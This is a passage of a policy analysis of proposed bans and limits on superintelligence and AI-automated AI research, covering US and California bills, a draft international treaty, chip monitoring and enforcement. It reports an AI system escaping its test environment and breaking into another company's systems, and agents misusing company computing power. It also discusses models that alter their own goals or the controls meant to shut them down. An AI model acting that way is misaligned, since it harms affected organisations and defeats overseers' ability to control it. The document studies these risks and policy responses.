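The bill bans superintelligence, which it defines as any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition resembles the British bill's focus on threats to the state.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. In Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching people is roughly what AI companies call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the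 company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which comes close to saying that it met the summary's definition.

The table applies four definitions to the strongest models of late 2026.

| Source of the definition | What the AI must do | Do the strongest models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's introductory note | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
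| The statement's launch announcement | Outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| The bill's early September summary | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
| The bill as introduced | Exceed human performance in most domains or tasks | Depends which humans |

Even people who expect very fast progress think the statement's threshold lies ahead. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He treats this as a startling forecast.

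The introduced bill is harder to apply because "human" could mean an average adult or a specialist. The best models probably beat an average adult at most written, desk-based tasks, but they don't beat the leading specialist in most fields. A prosecutor would compare the model with the average adult, and a defence lawyer would compare it with the specialist. They could also argue about which tasks count. In October 2025, when models already scored highly on narrower benchmarks, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI found that the best agent could complete only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. That figure is out of date, but the same model could still pass one reasonable test and fail another.

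President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less useful. He said in September that he would use it for AI in general, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

### Recognising superintelligence before it exists

To prevent superintelligence, a ban has to take effect while developers are still building it. But developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it after training, so nobody can be sure that a model violates the ban until it already exists.

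The bill's sponsors appear to have considered this possibility, since their summary has the new agency supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The agency might be able to destroy a system that is merely better than people at most tasks. But a system that meets the second definition can, by assumption, disempower humanity, so it could probably stop an agency from destroying it.

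A regulator could stop development before it reaches superintelligence, but the faster AI improves AI, the larger the safety margin has to be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Forecasts like this are very uncertain, but if this one were right, a review as slow as METR's of Anthropic's July models would take up almost a third of the remaining time. A regulator would have to set the limit well below superintelligence, which would ban many systems that are not dangerous.

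### Why lawyers object to banning an outcome

A criminal law should let people know in advance what they must not do. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. An engineer who starts a training run knows how much computing power and what data it will use, but not whether the finished model will outperform people in most domains. A law that forbids that outcome gives the engineer little guidance.

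The difficulty of predicting a training run does not make a ban on superintelligence unjust, at least for a developer who ignored clear warnings. The law already punishes dangerous outcomes. A driver who kills someone through recklessness commits a crime without having planned the death, and the law does not have to list every dangerous way to drive. The Sanders-Casar bill similarly covers reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

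The comparison fails on prevention, because society can survive a fatal crash, prosecute the driver and deter others, but a trial would come too late if superintelligence had already disempowered humanity. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel. The law restricts both the bombs and who may hold the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make them, which inspectors can measure. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve. Drafters who want to act early therefore look for other warning signs, and AI that can do AI research is an obvious one.

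### How a ban on the result came to cover the method

Besides superintelligence, the bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that has even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping someone design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

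Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A company could answer that its models automate only parts of the process while people still choose the direction. It would have more trouble disputing the phrase "greatly accelerate". According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, and Cotra thinks it already has. That statement to investors would make it hard for Anthropic to argue in court that the acceleration was not great.

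Human approval can make AI research lawful under ControlAI's draft, but it makes no difference under the American bill, because the offence is having a model with the banned ability. A hospital that ran a frontier model on its own computers to summarise patient records would possess a banned system if the model could also greatly accelerate AI research, even if nobody there had ever trained an AI. Casar probably does not want this, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A rule about how people use a model, like ControlAI's, would spare the hospital but be harder to enforce.

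American legislators have since moved further toward banning the method. Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In November, a day after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

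## Temporary bans, human approval and the problem of enforcement

Several proposals would slow or temporarily stop automated AI research rather than ban it permanently. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Proposal | Who decides | What would lift the limit | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US House bill) | Companies | There is no limit to lift | Everything |
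| *Pacing the Frontier* (petition by AI company staff) | Governments, under a future international framework | Not specified | Everything, for now |
| Scientists' 2024 red line | Not specified; in practice, probably company staff | Human approval, case by case | AI research that people approve and assist |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California bill) | The state's emergency services office | A quarterly review could loosen it | Self-improvement work within a cap and after a wait |
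| Calls by Volker Türk and the Future of Life Institute | Companies, under pressure from governments | Research that makes self-improvement safe | Unclear, because nobody has defined the limit |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned US House bill) | A new federal agency | Federal safeguards plus the agency's approval | Licensed models that do not improve themselves |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | A council led by the US and China | A safe way to develop superintelligence | Existing AI and small training runs |

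### Measuring automated research

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act a month after an AI system escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. Under the bill, federal evaluators could ask companies how much AI development they complete without human review, and would test whether new models can do AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from his office, argues that Washington cannot currently track these abilities, partly because the public does not always see a company's most advanced systems.

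The power to request figures seems to depend on testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without one might not have to disclose anything. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), one AI developer's June 2026 blueprint would also have federal evaluators measure recursive self-improvement. But the blueprint would turn existing and pending state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, which could block stricter limits such as California's.

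### The pacing petition and the companies' positions

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 1,224 original signatories all worked at leading AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

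The US government already had some power to restrict AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But a company can still use a withheld model to build the next one, so controlling releases does little to slow automated research.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that an AI that designs its own successor is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Scientific American quotes a passage in which the company says it wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* records Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could also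 leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up".

In its endorsement, OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest, and the company helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company promised in its endorsement to slow down alone.

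In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. A week later, Amodei proposed more coordination between companies, along with outside evaluation and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). But a private agreement might break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. One OpenAI signatory of the petition raised this problem, which is a reason to involve governments.

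Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, thought the petition understated the danger. The petition lists better security and oversight among the possible benefits of extra time, but Soares doubts that either would restrain a superintelligent system that could improve itself. If he is right, a short pause would help only if researchers used it to solve a much harder problem.

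### What counts as human approval

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers AI systems building other systems of similar or greater ability.

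The word "assistance" makes this stricter than ControlAI's draft British law, which requires only that a person specify or approve each material stage. A researcher who approves a plan that an agent then carries out alone would meet the approval requirement, but arguably has not assisted the work.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. It proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development:

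1. The company's staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate the process.
2. The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. It should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research.
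4. It should have strong enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software.

The first safeguard is meant to stop people from approving proposals without reading them. It's also the hardest to meet, since OpenAI's agents already do more work than its research staff. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents misused its systems and no federal agency had advance warning, which shows why the second and third safeguards matter. But none of the four directly limits the pace of research, so a company could meet them all and still run the loop as fast as its staff could follow.

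### California's cap and waiting period

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that companies can devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the wider package as including a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI, which may refer to the waiting period.

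The waiting period could slow the loop even if research became very fast. Suppose a company takes four months to develop a model and must then wait three months before using it to train the next, so each generation takes seven months. If AI help cut development to one month, each generation would still take four months. The company would move 1.75 times as fast with AI help, compared with four times as fast if there had never been a waiting period. It could recover some time by training with an older model while it waited.

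The cap is easier to get around, because a company that doubles its total computing power can double the amount it uses for self-improvement without exceeding its permitted share. Enforcing the cap also requires deciding which work counts toward it. Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them, but many experiments serve both purposes.

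### Limits that last until self-improvement is safe

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, published an open letter on 14 September calling AI companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted governments to require incident reports and verify what AI systems can do. Two weeks later, Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, endorsed another of Türk's requests. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) argues that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until someone has done the research to make it safe.

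This goes further than the institute's 2025 statement. But "limit" could mean anything from a small reduction to a complete halt. Brakel also doesn't specify who would judge the safety research, and neither does Türk's request as Brakel relays it. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the institute also signed, tries to fix these problems by asking governments to replace the companies' own limits with a common threshold that independent experts can verify.

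Such a threshold would be hard to set. Anthropic's own threshold is roughly double its earlier pace, and METR's range of estimates was too wide to show whether the company had crossed it. A threshold based on a model's test performance would be easier to verify but would measure the acceleration less directly.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

On 29 September, Stan reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned to introduce a bill for a temporary ban and had given CNBC a summary of it. According to the summary, the bill would ban recursive self-improvement and models that, on their own, alter their main goals or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency could therefore keep the ban in force after writing its rules, whereas the Sanders-Casar pause would end once a new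 department had staff and clear rules.

The summary leaves unclear what it means for a model to "recursively self-improve". If the term covers only a model that redesigns itself without human involvement, the ban would change little for now. If it also covers Claude helping to build the next Claude, the ban would stop the quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, and perhaps much of its ordinary coding.

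The agency would license the training and release of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every leading lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logging could face criminal penalties. The logging rule is especially useful because auditors need logs to find out what an agent did and whether anyone approved it.

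### What an inspector can see

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and which only a few companies can make. Research is much easier to hide. A better training method might be a few lines of code, which a researcher could memorise and take elsewhere.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to deal with both problems. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, would halt progress toward superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think might take decades. It sets three rules for training:

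- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs need neither.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in ControlAI's licensing plan and the Sanders-Casar bill. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would prevent a company from training another model at that scale, although people could keep using DeepSeek-R1.

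The treaty also limits chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses half of that capacity, 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly, but would take years to break the outright ban.

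Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the monitoring.

As with ControlAI's thresholds, better algorithms would weaken these limits. At the pace Forethought estimates, in 40 months a training run of 10^22 operations would do what takes 10^24 today, and it would need no approval or monitoring. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, such as a method for training a large model across many small, hidden clusters.

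In some ways, automated research is easier to detect than human research. A million AI researchers would need data centres to run on, and their software can record every instruction and result. But chip monitoring under the treaty starts by checking whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. An agent designing a training algorithm and a chatbot answering a customer both run on existing models. To tell them apart, an inspector might have to read their output, which could expose trade secrets and private conversations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

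They also warned in November 2025 that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. They wanted to stop progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents were already doing some of that research unaided. Companies would keep those agents under the treaty, because it would let people continue using current AI. The treaty would therefore have to rely more on its research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify.

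### Would China carry on?

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if the United States and China paused together, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide.

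A unilateral ban only on using AI to do AI research would erode a country's lead more slowly than a full pause. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, measured at the pace of research without AI help, and Chinese companies use AI to work at twice that pace. The Americans would lose their lead in three months if they stopped all research, and in six if they gave up only the AI help. Six months is still short, so the ban would need to lead to an agreement quickly.

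China might have reasons to sign a treaty. It would suffer as much as anyone from losing control of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that under their treaty America would give up its technological lead. The 2024 red line shows that some leading Chinese scientists favour a limit, although they do not speak for their government. Khanna's bill would have the administration seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls to deter China from building dangerous AI. The objection is strong against an American ban with no plan for China, but weaker if the ban is an opening offer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

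### Would a ban hold back safety research?

AI agents help safety researchers too. Mowshowitz quotes one observer who thought slowing down was pointless until he saw how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. The observer now thinks an extra six months might be decisive. A ban that took agents away from those researchers would waste much of the time it gained.

Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but companies would have an incentive to stretch the definition to cover other work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. The treaty avoids some of this problem by letting people keep using existing models, though its research restrictions could still cover safety work that also advances capabilities. A rule based on human approval would preserve more of AI's help with safety research, but would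 cause some delay. Under Khanna's bill, the agency could approve safety projects first, but researchers would have to wait for the agency to be set up.

### Would the leading company keep its lead?

A ban could also protect whichever company is ahead when it starts. That company would keep its best model, while its rivals could no longer use AI to catch up. Licences and audits would add to the problem, because they burden small companies more than large ones.

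The main reply is that an unrestricted loop could concentrate power much more. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a company with a six-month lead would be ahead by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. A ban would prevent that, and the leader would probably give up the most, since it has the best AI researchers. The treaty would instead concentrate power in governments, above all those of the US and China. Scher and colleagues admit that this carries some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the current path is riskier.

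In June 2026, Jeremy Howard suggested a limit that he does not personally favour. Only the company with the best model would stop using it for its own research.

If only one company followed this rule, a less cautious rival would soon overtake it, which is what Anthropic says it fears. The rule would work better if every company had to follow it whenever it was in the lead. The leader could then never use its best model to pull away, so the companies would move closer together. But an inspector would have to know which company was ahead, and a company could avoid the restriction by hiding its strongest model.
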